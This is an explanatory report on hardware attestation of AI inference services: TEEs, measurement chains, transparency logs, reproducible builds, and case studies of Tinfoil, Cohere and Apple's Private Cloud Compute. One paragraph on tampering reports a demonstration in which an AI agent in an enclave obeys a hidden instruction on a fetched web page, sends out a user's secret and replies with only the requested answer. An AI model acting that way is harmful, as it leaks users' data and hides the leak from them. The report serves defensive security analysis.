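# Hardware attestation of AI workloads and the need for auditable source code

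## What hardware attestation proves and where trust in the software enters

Hardware attestation lets someone check remotely which software a computer has loaded. A chip in the computer calculates a short fingerprint of the software, signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to the chip's manufacturer, and sends the signed fingerprint to whoever asked for it. Companies that run AI services use attestation to back their privacy promises. Someone who types a medical question into a chatbot normally has only the company's word that its staff will not read it. With attestation, the person's phone can check that the server runs a particular program and send the question only if it does.

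How useful this check is depends on what people know about the program. The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't describe it, and companies often keep their source code secret. A user may therefore have good evidence that a server runs a particular program when nobody outside the company knows anything about that program. This raises the question of whether attestation needs source code that outsiders can audit, or whether less disclosure is enough.

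### Trusted execution environments

Attestation is one half of confidential computing. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX isolates a single process. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine together with its operating system, known as a confidential virtual machine.

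Language models also need graphics processors. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a confidential virtual machine can check a graphics processor that supports confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's H100, and then extend its protection boundary to include it. The paper names Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a service of this type and mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

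A TEE reduces what the user has to rely on. On an ordinary server, the user depends on the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and every administrator with access to either. With a TEE, according to *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), the user depends only on the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code inside the enclave. These make up the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

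The code inside the enclave must still be trusted because the isolation keeps outsiders from reading the enclave's memory but does not stop the enclave's own software from sending data out. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine does not restrict network traffic or disk writes, and that the hardware's protection does not extend to data on disk unless the software encrypts it. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, also holds that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system.

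### The attestation exchange

The fingerprint in an attestation, called a measurement, is a cryptographic digest of the code and initial data in the TEE. A hash function turns input of any size into a digest of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second program with the same digest or recover a program from its digest.

1. The operator starts the TEE. The hardware hashes the code and initial data as they load, which gives the measurement *m* = H(code and initial data).
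2. The user's device picks an unpredictable number, the nonce *n*, and sends it to the server.
3. The TEE requests a report from the chip. The report contains *m*, *n* and, in many designs, a digest of a public key *k* that the TEE has generated inside its protected memory. The chip signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The device follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which it already has a copy, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. It then checks the signature.
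5. The device compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
6. The device compares *m* with the reference value *m*<sub>ref</sub>, the measurement it expects.
7. If everything matches, the device opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key for *k* can read.

Steps 4 to 6 are the three checks that Bicakci (2026) lists in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a proposal for public agencies that want to score grant applications with a language model. The signature check rules out a report from a fake chip, and the nonce check rules out an old report that the operator saved and replayed. Only the comparison of *m* with *m*<sub>ref</sub> concerns which software is running.

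Step 7 matters as much as the checks. Without it, an operator could fetch a genuine report from a genuine enclave and then receive the user's messages on another machine. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) therefore requires a secure association between the evidence and the environment it describes. The usual solution, attested TLS, combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections.

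The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the device asked for it, but the chip may have computed the measurement weeks earlier, when the server started. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change immediately after the signature. Signed timestamps would give more precise timing, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the enclave, which the operator controls.

### The parties and whom they must trust

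*RFC 9334* is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It sets out an architecture called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) that names the parties in the exchange. The table applies these names to a chat service.

| Role | Task | In a chat service | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence (the signed report) | The server's TEE | The verifier, where the evidence contains sensitive details |
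| Endorser | Vouches for the chip's ability to measure and sign | The chip manufacturer | Sometimes the verifier, before handing over its endorsements |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The developer of the server software | Sometimes the verifier, before handing over its values |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against endorsements and reference values | Code in the user's app, or a separate service | The endorser and the reference value provider |
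| Relying party | Decides whether to go ahead | The user, through the app | The verifier, and so everyone whom the verifier trusts |

No further check supports trust in the endorser. Birkholz and colleagues call a component a "root of trust" if someone has to vouch for it because there is no evidence about it. For a TEE, the root of trust consists of the hardware key and the manufacturer's certificates.

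One organisation can hold several roles. A chat company that writes the server software, announces the reference value and ships the app is both reference value provider and verifier, and may run the attester as well. The chip manufacturer is then the only independent party. An outside verifier helps only if it can get the reference value from a source other than the company. No such source exists for closed software, and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) concludes that the relying party must then trust the reference value provider fully for everything beyond the digest itself.

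### What the measurement covers

The measurement in step 1 describes the TEE at launch. SGX records it in a field named MRENCLAVE, SEV-SNP in MEASUREMENT and TDX in MRTD. For a small enclave that does one job, this measurement may cover all the code that will run. But a confidential virtual machine boots an operating system and then loads libraries, scripts and applications that the launch measurement may not include.

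Engineers deal with this by measuring in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a similar chain with four levels, from the physical platform through its firmware to the guest system and "ideally, its workloads". A chain that stops at the guest system does not identify the chat server.

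Measurements taken while the system runs can fill the gap. Following a policy, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs access them and writes each file's path and digest to a log. It also adds every entry to a register that software can extend but cannot rewrite. Each new register value is a hash of the old value and the new entry, so the final value depends on every entry and their order. The verifier recomputes this chain from the log and compares the result with the register's value in the signed report. In TDX, the registers are part of the processor's design. Wilde and colleagues note that TDX exposes five measurement registers, four of which the system can update at runtime, while SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement. On SEV-SNP, the register can belong to a virtual security module that runs inside the guest, at a separate privilege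 level from the guest's operating system.

The verifier can apply rules to the log instead of making a single comparison. For example, Imamura describes a policy that accepts a range of library versions but rejects those with known severe vulnerabilities. However, IMA records files, so it does not detect an attack that exploits a bug to alter a running program only in memory. Runtime measurement also depends on the kernel that performs it, so the launch measurement must still establish that the kernel is the right one.

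Two servers with identical launch measurements can run different models, because an inference server (the program that runs the model) loads the model's weights as data, usually from a large file after launch. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. For a service with an open-source server and secret weights, Imamura proposes that the server compute a digest of the weight file while loading it and include that digest in the attestation evidence. The verifier can trust the digest after reading the server's code and confirming that it computes the digest correctly. If the server's code is also secret, the verifier cannot check how the digest was produced. The same reasoning applies to a system prompt or configuration file loaded after launch.

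### The problem that Sadeghi and Stüble raised in 2004

In 2004 attestation was a feature planned for personal computers. An industry alliance, the Trusted Computing Group, had specified a security chip that would sign a chain of digests covering the machine's startup software. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, found that the scheme rested on two assumptions about software. The first is that nobody can change the platform's state after the measurement. The second is that a remote party, called the challenger, can tell from a valid set of digests whether the platform is trustworthy.

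Sadeghi and Stüble considered both too strong. Attackers could exploit bugs in the operating systems of the time to manipulate them after startup. To judge a configuration from its digests, the challenger would in theory have to analyse every operating system at every patch level, and they thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to define the trustworthiness of such complex platforms at all. The challenger needs to know whether the platform has certain properties, such as separating processes from each other or containing safeguards that conform to privacy law, rather than its exact configuration. A digest only identifies the configuration, so the challenger cannot calculate these properties from it.

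Sadeghi and Stüble argued that a challenger unable to evaluate thousands of configurations would accept a few mainstream ones and shut out the rest, including Linux. A full list of a machine's software would also help attackers, and every patch would change the digests and lock users out of data tied to the old ones. They proposed that a trusted third party certify that configuration S<sub>0</sub> provides property P. The chip would then attest the property, and the challenger would never see the configuration. The third party would still have to examine the software, and their paper does not cover how.

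In the 2004 paper, the typical challenger was a content provider checking a customer's computer. With an AI chat service, the customer is the challenger and the computer belongs to the company. The worry about shutting out Linux matters much less here, but judging a configuration is harder. A content provider in 2004 could at least obtain and study the operating system that a digest identified. The customer of a closed AI service cannot obtain the program, and in Imamura's words can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". Imamura proposes certifying properties of hidden code by running the audits inside enclaves, an idea that comes directly from the 2004 paper.

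### Four levels of disclosure

What a verifier can learn beyond the digest depends on what the developer publishes. Four levels are worth separating.

- Digest only. The developer hands out the reference value and nothing else. The verifier can check that a server matches it.
- Digest in a public log. The developer also enters each reference value in a transparency log, a public append-only record of released software. Outsiders can see how many versions exist and when each appeared, though not what they contain.
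- Public binary. The developer publishes the executable program. Outsiders can compute the measurement themselves, run the program and take it apart, but they have to work from machine code.
- Public source with a reproducible build. The developer publishes the source code and enough about the build for outsiders to compile it and arrive at the same measurement.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that uses such a log and processes data from users' devices in TEEs. The developer publishes signed statements about its binaries to Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, a signature confirming that the entry is in the log. A user's device can require this proof before it accepts a server's attestation, and anyone can keep watch on the developer by monitoring the log for new entries under the developer's key. The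 entries lead to open-source code and build instructions, so the system combines the log with the highest of the four levels.

Logs typically use a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes in which changing an old entry changes the hash at the top. This exposes alterations within one history, but Shiina and colleagues warn that a log's operator could still show different histories to different readers (a "split view") or present an old history as the current one. To detect this, readers or independent witnesses acting for them have to compare what the readers received.

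A reproducible build gives the same bits whenever anyone compiles the same source in the same specified environment. Wilde and colleagues distinguish this bit-by-bit reproducibility from a looser, semantic kind, in which two binaries behave identically but differ in their bytes. Attestation requires the bit-by-bit kind, because one differing byte changes the digest. Ordinary compilation often isn't reproducible for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp that the compiler writes into the program. Wilde and colleagues could not reproduce 91% of the 115 TEE deployments they studied. If a build is reproducible, a few skilled people can read the source, compile it and publish the measurement, and other users can rely on their result.

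*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes another scale, with three increasing levels of transparency for organisations, and reports a study in which more than 800 non-experts felt more comfortable as transparency increased. The study also found misconceptions about what transparency means, so the participants' comfort is poor evidence of security. An earlier version, *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024), states that attestation alone cannot guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors. It also describes open source code and audits as incomplete without some accountability for the reviewers.

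### Five kinds of tampering

Users of an attested service have five kinds of tampering to fear.

- Operator substitution: whoever runs the servers changes the software after its release.
- Source mismatch: the binary does not match the source code that the developer claims to have compiled.
- Targeted build: the developer serves one user a special version.
- Misbehaving source: the stated source code itself does something that users would object to, by design or by mistake.
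- Hardware compromise: an attacker breaks the chip's isolation or obtains an attestation key.

A hypothetical chat company promises not to store conversations. It rents confidential virtual machines from a cloud host, keeps its server code secret and releases only a digest, which begins a41f. The company's app contains this digest as its reference value and runs the exchange described above before it sends a message.

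Suppose an administrator at the cloud host wants to read conversations and adds a few lines to the server software that copy every message to a file. The altered software produces a different measurement, say 7c02. The administrator cannot make the chip sign a41f while the altered software is loaded, and sending a saved report from last week would fail because it contains the wrong nonce. The app finds that 7c02 differs from a41f and refuses to connect. Comparing the digests detects the operator's substitution without anyone having to read the source code.

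This works only if the administrator cannot alter the program's behaviour through something outside the measurement. Imamura notes that a library in the surrounding system can change while the application's own digest stays the same. The administrator must also have no control over the reference value. The chat company does control it, so it can add the same few lines, release the new version, update the app's reference value to 7c02 and pass every check. A user who wrote down the old digest will notice the change, but a security patch would also have changed the digest.

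The check also can't detect a source mismatch, because the chip hashes the binary, not the source. Suppose the company says that the binary with hash a41f was compiled from code that a respected consultant has read. The chip's signature would be equally valid if the company had compiled something else. To verify the claim, an outsider would have to compile the consultant's copy and compare measurements, which requires both the source and a reproducible build.

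For a targeted build, the company prepares a second version that records conversations and has a digest beginning e590. It sends one journalist an app update with e590 as the reference value and directs her traffic to a server running this version. Her app reports success, as does everyone else's. Users who each run the check alone cannot detect that her reference value differs from theirs. A public log would make e590 public if the journalist's app requires an inclusion proof and she sees the same log as everyone else. Even then, e590 would look like an ordinary release to people who cannot inspect it.

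Sadeghi and Stüble's argument applies most closely when the fault is in the source code itself. If a41f has copied conversations to the company since its first release, the chip still measures it correctly, every user receives the same version, and the reference value always matches. The fault may also be accidental. Shiina and colleagues ran a demonstration with an AI agent inside a TEE. A user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page that the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent followed the instruction, then answered with only the opening hours. The server was running the expected software throughout. Finding such faults requires examining or testing the software. Access to the source makes them easier to find but does not guarantee that they will be found.

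An attacker who compromises the hardware and extracts an attestation key can sign any measurement with any nonce, so the app sees a41f no matter what the server runs. Imamura cites one such attack, TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Publishing the source code does not protect against it, because the attacker can sign the digest of a published program as easily as that of a secret one.

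## Services that publish their source code, and how often others can reproduce it

Tinfoil, a company that sells access to language models running inside enclaves, designed its service to meet the highest of the four levels of disclosure. It publishes the enclave's source code on GitHub and records the measurement of every release in a public log. A customer's software looks up the expected measurement in that log before it sends a prompt. According to Tinfoil, anyone can check that the published code produced the measurement by rebuilding the software and comparing the result.

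Few TEE projects offer this much. When their rebuilds failed to match the official releases, Wilde and colleagues found mostly mundane causes, such as a directory name missing from the build instructions.

### From source code to a running server

According to Tinfoil's documentation page *Backend infrastructure*, each release starts with a configuration file that lists digests of the firmware, the virtual machine image and the model weights. Tinfoil commits this file to a public GitHub repository. GitHub's build servers then assemble the enclave image, calculate the measurement that the hardware should report, and publish that measurement in the transparency log of Sigstore, a Linux Foundation project. Sigstore issues the signing certificate to the GitHub workflow rather than to Tinfoil's staff, so a log entry is evidence that GitHub's servers ran the build.

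A server goes through the following checks as it starts.

1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's command line, a short text of settings that the kernel receives at startup. Tinfoil puts the digest of the configuration file into this text.
2. The startup program hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the digest in the command line.
3. The kernel opens the model weights as a read-only volume and checks them against the digest in the configuration file.
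4. The startup program checks the attestation of each NVIDIA graphics processor and stops if one of them is not in confidential computing mode.
5. The inference server starts. Tinfoil uses vLLM, an open-source program.

The launch measurement covers the weights and graphics processors indirectly, because the measured software stops if either fails its checks. The processor itself never hashes the weights or examines the graphics processors.

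Tinfoil's software library checks the attestation report and the connection's key on the customer's machine, and takes the reference value from the signed log entry. Tinfoil avoids outside attestation services because it thinks relying on one would make the verification circular.

The customer's machine checks the enclave of a router, which runs separately from the models. The router picks a server for each request, handles extras such as web search, and counts tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. Before forwarding a request, the router checks the model server's measurement in the same way. The router's compiled code includes the list that assigns each model to a source repository, so Tinfoil can't change an assignment without changing the router's measurement.

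For billing, the router sends a record of each request out of the enclave to a Tinfoil system whose code is closed. Tinfoil writes that these records contain token counts, a timestamp, the customer's API key and similar details, but no text from prompts or answers. A customer can't confirm this from the router's digest, but the code that composes the records is public and part of the measured router, so an auditor can read it to see exactly what leaves the enclave.

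### What Tinfoil's customers still rely on

A log entry identifies the binary that GitHub's servers built, but Tinfoil concedes that the entry alone does not prove that the binary matches the published source. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025), which first described the design, presented reproducible builds as a goal, and customers had to rely on GitHub to compile the code faithfully. Tinfoil now says that the virtual machine image is byte-for-byte reproducible, but its software was not among the projects that Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild. Rebuilding the image for every connection would take too long, so the customer's software doesn't do it, and customers still rely on GitHub unless somebody outside Tinfoil rebuilds the releases and publishes the result.

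The other dependencies Tinfoil lists include the chip makers (NVIDIA, AMD and Intel), Sigstore, and the compiler for Go, the programming language Tinfoil uses. A rebuild does not remove the dependence on the compiler, because an auditor who uses the same faulty compiler will get the same faulty binary. Customers also rely on the program that performs the checks on their own machines. Tinfoil publishes that program's source, and a customer with the necessary skills can compile it.

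Auditing the whole enclave takes more work than auditing Tinfoil's own code. Tinfoil wrote in 2025 that its enclave code fit into a handful of files, few enough for a language model to read at once. But the enclave also contains a Linux kernel, a stripped-down Ubuntu system and vLLM, and a fault in any of these could expose a prompt. They are also open source, but their code is far longer, and most auditors will trust it because of its developers' reputation.

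New releases are a further weakness. By default, the customer's software accepts new releases from Tinfoil's repository, even one published an hour ago that nobody has read. The log ensures that a harmful release leaves a trace, which helps investigators afterwards but does not protect prompts sent in the meantime. Customers can pin a release so that the software accepts only that version, but Tinfoil still labels this feature as beta. Even if a customer pins the router, the model servers can still change, because the router looks up the latest release in each model's repository.

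### Binding open weights to the measurement

Customers of an inference service also want to know which model they are using. A provider could save money by serving a quantised version, whose weights have lower numerical precision, under the original model's name. Tinfoil (2026) describes a tool, Modelwrap, that lets customers check for this.

Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4,096-byte blocks and calculates a 32-byte digest of each. It then packs every 128 digests into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats the process until a single root digest is left. For 140 gigabytes of weights, there are about 34 million data blocks with four layers of digests above them. Because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest, the tree adds about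 0.8% to the size of the image, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements.

The root digest goes into the configuration file, so the launch measurement covers it. When the inference server later reads a block of weights, dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, hashes the block and checks the result against the stored digests, up to the root. If any digest doesn't match, the read fails. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

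Checking every read of the weight files protects them from the cloud host, which controls the disk. Signing the files and checking the signature once would be simpler, but the host could then alter them after the check and before the server loads them. In Tinfoil's tests, checking every read made loading from a fast disk about 80% slower, but there is no further slowdown once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory. The one-time preparation of the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model.

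Anyone can check public weights by running Modelwrap on the same Hugging Face version and comparing the root digests. Nobody can audit a model by reading its billions of weights, but outsiders can run and test the identical model. If a company uses Modelwrap on private weights, its customers can confirm that the model hasn't changed, but they can't learn anything else about it from the digest.

### Cohere's Model Vault

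Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers a service called Model Vault that runs its models on machines dedicated to individual customers. On 16 September 2026 it added an encrypted version that runs in confidential virtual machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that Cohere planned to release the full serving stack as open source so that independent auditors could confirm that the software does not log, export or leak data.

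It is unclear whether Cohere has carried out this plan. *Remote Attestation*, a page of the product's documentation, states in the present tense that the virtual machine image and the workload are open source and that anyone can rebuild them to check the measurements. It names a public GitHub repository, Integritee, for the policies, which contain the expected measurements, but it names no repository for the source code. With the policies, a customer can confirm that a vault runs a version Cohere has approved and entered in a public log, but cannot check what that version does with a prompt.

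Customers run a Cohere program called the OHTTP proxy, which encrypts their prompts and helps check the attestation evidence. On AMD machines, the proxy checks the processor's report itself and uses an NVIDIA service to check the graphics processor. On Intel machines, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes, which the proxy then verifies. Because the proxy handles the prompts before they are encrypted, a bad proxy could send them anywhere. Cohere distributes the proxy as a ready-made container image. The sample command in its instructions fetches the newest version, but Cohere advises customers to specify a fixed version in production.

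Cohere's *Security Model* lists the company itself among the parties that customers do not have to trust. This is fair for Cohere as an operator, since its staff cannot read the enclave's memory. But Cohere also writes the workload, the policies and the proxy, and customers must trust the company as their author unless they, or someone they trust, can inspect the code and rebuild it. Cohere acknowledges that even then, some firmware and virtual-device software from the chip makers and the cloud platform remains closed source.

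### Receipts for individual answers

An attestation report describes a server but not the individual answers it produces. A hospital that later wants to show which system produced a summary of a patient's file would need more than the report. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such evidence. It is an individual's draft within the IETF, not a finished standard.

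After each answer, the server inside the enclave would sign a receipt containing the enclave's measurements and digests of the model, the request, the response and the attestation report. Someone who has kept the request and response can hash them and compare the results with the digests in the receipt. To rely on the receipt, that person must also verify the attestation report and confirm that the signing key belongs to the enclave described in the report.

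Tsyrulnikov notes that the two digests in a receipt commit the server to a request and a response, but don't prove that the model produced the response from the request. The model's digest also doesn't prove that the server loaded that model. Because the server computes these digests itself, somebody has to examine its code before the receipts are worth collecting. The first version of the format also leaves out graphics processors, so a receipt for a large language model would cover only part of the machine.

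### How Wilde and colleagues tested 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues found 232 candidates in a GitHub list of open-source SGX software and 35 by searching the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept software that runs in a TEE or becomes part of what runs there. Marketplace products had to be available to buy without prior negotiation. Every project also had to be active, meaning its developers had changed the code since January 2020, had not archived it by the end of 2025, and did not describe it as unfit for production. This left 95 projects from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, with one project in both groups.

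To reproduce a build, an outsider needs the source code and something to compare the result with. The researchers accepted either a published measurement or a released binary from which they could calculate one.

| What the developers publish | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Source code and a reference | 27 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| A reference only | 7 |
| Neither | 22 |

On these counts, 88 of the 115 deployments (77%) failed before anyone tried to compile them, although the paper's abstract gives 80%. The researchers then tried to build the other 27. Two would not compile because software they needed was no longer available. Seven gave the right measurement with public documentation alone, including the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. Three more did so after the developers supplied missing information. The ten reproducible builds are 8.7% of all the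 deployments and 37% of the 27 with both source code and a reference.

None of the 31 academic prototypes in the sample was reproducible. Among the other 84 projects, 12% were reproducible, and the rate varied with the build tools that developers used.

| Main build system | Projects | Reproducible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
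| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Nix, Bazel and Yocto make developers specify the exact version of everything that goes into a build. A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for assembling software, and an instruction to install a package usually fetches whatever version is current that day. The differences in the table are statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.012), but the highest rate is based on three successes out of seven. A team that chooses Nix may also already care about reproducibility, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the team.

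Wilde and colleagues reproduced four of 14 SEV-SNP projects, six of 65 SGX projects and none of the three TDX projects. The difference between types of chip was not statistically significant (p = 0.099), and they conclude that reproducibility problems are unrelated to the chip. But with so few SEV-SNP and TDX projects, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

These rates are hard to apply to AI services. Of the 115 deployments, 95 use SGX, whereas services such as Tinfoil and Model Vault run in confidential virtual machines with graphics processors attached. Many of the 27 projects the researchers tried to build are blockchain software, databases or developer tools. Some of the software on the GitHub list may have no outside users to check a measurement, which would explain why its developers never published one. An AI service that advertises attestation has more reason to publish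 a reference value, but reproducing that value means rebuilding a larger system, including a whole operating system and graphics drivers.

### Why the builds differed

Engineers have long known the usual reasons why builds of the same source code differ. A compiler may write a timestamp or the full path of the source files into the binary. File systems may list the same files in a different order, archives record who owned each file and when it last changed, and some compilers generate random identifiers. Wilde and colleagues failed to reproduce 20 of the 27 projects on their own, and found the cause for nine of those 20.

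Version 5.0.6 of the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's software for applications that several organisations run together, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The cause was the name of the build directory, which differed from the one on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's developers told the researchers the name they had used, and with it the measurement matched. For a newer version, which runs on SEV-SNP, Microsoft added instructions for reproducible builds, and the researchers reproduced it without help.

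The instructions for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the developers had made the official release on Debian 11. The researchers matched the release only after they used Debian 11, the same versions of all other software and the same compiler settings.

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs confidential contracts in enclaves. Outsiders can't reproduce its production enclave bit for bit, even with better documentation, because the enclave includes a signature that the developers made with a secret key. The project promises that nobody can view the contracts, and outsiders can read the source code, but they have to take the developers' word that the production enclave was compiled from it. The project's newer software for SEV-SNP does not have this problem. On TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four runtime registers matched,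 and nobody has explained why the other three did not.

MongoDB-SGX, a version of the MongoDB database for enclaves, generates a new certificate each time someone builds it, and the certificate is included in the enclave's measurement. As a result, no two builds have the same measurement, even when the same developer makes both on the same machine. The developers could have had the enclave receive its certificate after attestation, but they chose the method that made the product easier to deploy.

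Even the developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, no longer knew everything that had gone into the release. In eleven other cases the researchers got no answer and could only guess. They examined two of these closely. One was Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX. They recovered the original file path from the published binary and rebuilt the software with it, but the measurement still didn't match.

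Every cause that Wilde and colleagues identified was benign. But an outsider who sees only a mismatch can't tell whether it came from a stray timestamp or a backdoor, because either would change the digest.

### What the developers said

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Asked what reproducibility meant, seven talked about other people obtaining the same results or output, and only three described compiling the same source code into the same binary. Eight gave reproducibility little or no priority, and one of them said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". Another participant treated it as a priority and would hold back a release over it.

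The cost doesn't seem prohibitive. One project assigned an employee to work on it full-time for five or six weeks. Another participant estimated that it had taken 5 to 10% of the development budget over the years, but found that customers lose interest when they learn what verification involves and settle for a checkbox. Another said that publishing everything at once has a disadvantage, because the source code of a security fix shows attackers the flaw before users have installed the fix.

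The researchers reproduced four of the SEV-SNP projects using only public documentation. These results don't support one maintainer's view that confidential virtual machines contain so much software that reproducing them is "virtually impossible". Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of these views is. The researchers sent 62 invitations, and developers with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to reply.

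### Whether attestation is useful without a reproducible build

Wilde and colleagues argue that remote attestation "loses its true meaning" if nobody can reproduce the measurement. In a 2024 talk at the FOSDEM software conference, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Poll and Meyer called attestation worthless without this reproducibility.

Users of Secret Network's SGX version cannot rule out a mismatch between the published source code and the code that is running. When a company advertises open source as proof of privacy, a build that others cannot reproduce undermines that claim.

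Even for Secret Network, attestation still detects when an operator substitutes different code, if users compare the measurement with the official release. An organisation that builds MongoDB-SGX itself and runs it on a rented server knows the measurement of its own build, so it can detect tampering by the cloud host even though nobody else could reproduce that build. The claim therefore holds when the user distrusts the developer, but it is too strong when the user distrusts only the operator or made the build.

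There are other ways to connect a measurement to a program. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, names two for enclaves that nobody can rebuild: trusting someone who has confirmed that the enclave is safe, or auditing its binary. A build service can also vouch for the compilation, as GitHub did for Tinfoil before Tinfoil had reproducible builds. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the compiler inside a TEE, so that users depend less on the build service's operator.

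A public binary is also enough to obtain the reference value. When a project had published no measurement, Wilde and colleagues calculated one from the released binary or the official Docker image. Apple publishes binaries, but only part of the source, for the servers that process AI requests from its devices.

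## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: published binaries and partial source

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, handles simple tasks on the device. For harder ones, the device sends the user's data to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service Apple introduced in 2024. Apple publishes the binary of every PCC version but little of the source, so PCC gives a good idea of how much outsiders can learn from binaries.

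Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the service.

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and they don't depend on outside equipment such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
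- Non-targetability: nobody can go after a particular user's data without attacking the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check these promises and confirm that the servers run the software they inspected.

### The path of a request

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that proofreading runs locally, while a request to summarise a long email in the Mail app goes to PCC. The device makes this choice without telling the user, and no setting restricts the device to local models.

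1. Some time beforehand, the device has shown Apple's identity service that it may use PCC and received a long-lived token. It has exchanged this for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to pay for one request.
2. The device asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer offers a small group that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation. The measurements must match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
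4. The device encrypts the email and the long-lived token with a key, and encrypts that key so that only the nodes that passed the check can recover it.
5. The device sends the package through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the contents.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token, which travels outside the encryption, and passes the package to a node.
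7. The node decrypts the package, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the email.

The device releases the data in step 4. A node with unlisted software never gets a usable key, so it could not read the email even if the package reached it.

Apple's nodes run only code on a list signed by Apple and loaded by the Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's chips. Nobody can extend the list while the node runs. According to Apple, the attestation therefore covers all the code on the node, which avoids the gap between launch and runtime in ordinary confidential virtual machines.

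Other limits are meant to contain mistakes in that code. The Secure Enclave generates new disk encryption keys at every restart and doesn't save the old ones, so whatever a program wrote to the data disk becomes unreadable. Nodes have no remote shell (the usual tool for administering a server from elsewhere) and no general logging system. Only the kinds of logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave a node.

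### Why a special build for one user would be noticeable

In the earlier example of a targeted build, a chat company made a version with the digest e590 for one journalist. To do the same with PCC, Apple would have to enter the build's digest in the public log, or her phone would refuse to use the server. Anyone monitoring the log would see the entry, and Apple has promised to publish the corresponding software.

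Apple would also have to get her requests to a server running e590, and the design hides which requests are hers. The relay conceals her internet address, the routing information leaves out her identity, and the tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In the standard RSA version, the device hashes its token to a number *h* and picks a random number *r*. It uses Apple's public key (*N*, *e*) to compute *h*·*r*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *N* and sends Apple the result. Apple applies its private key *d* and returns *h*<sup>*d*</sup>·*r* mod *N*. The device divides by *r* to get *h*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on the token. When the token later arrives with a request, Apple can check the signature but can't tell which device obtained it.

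An attacker who can't pick out the journalist has to attack many people at once. If e590 ran on 1% of the nodes and the load balancer chose at random, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of reaching it (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The attacker would also collect 1% of everyone else's requests and could recognise the journalist's only by their contents. Apple says outsiders can audit the load balancer's choices statistically, in case an attacker controls both the load balancer and a node.

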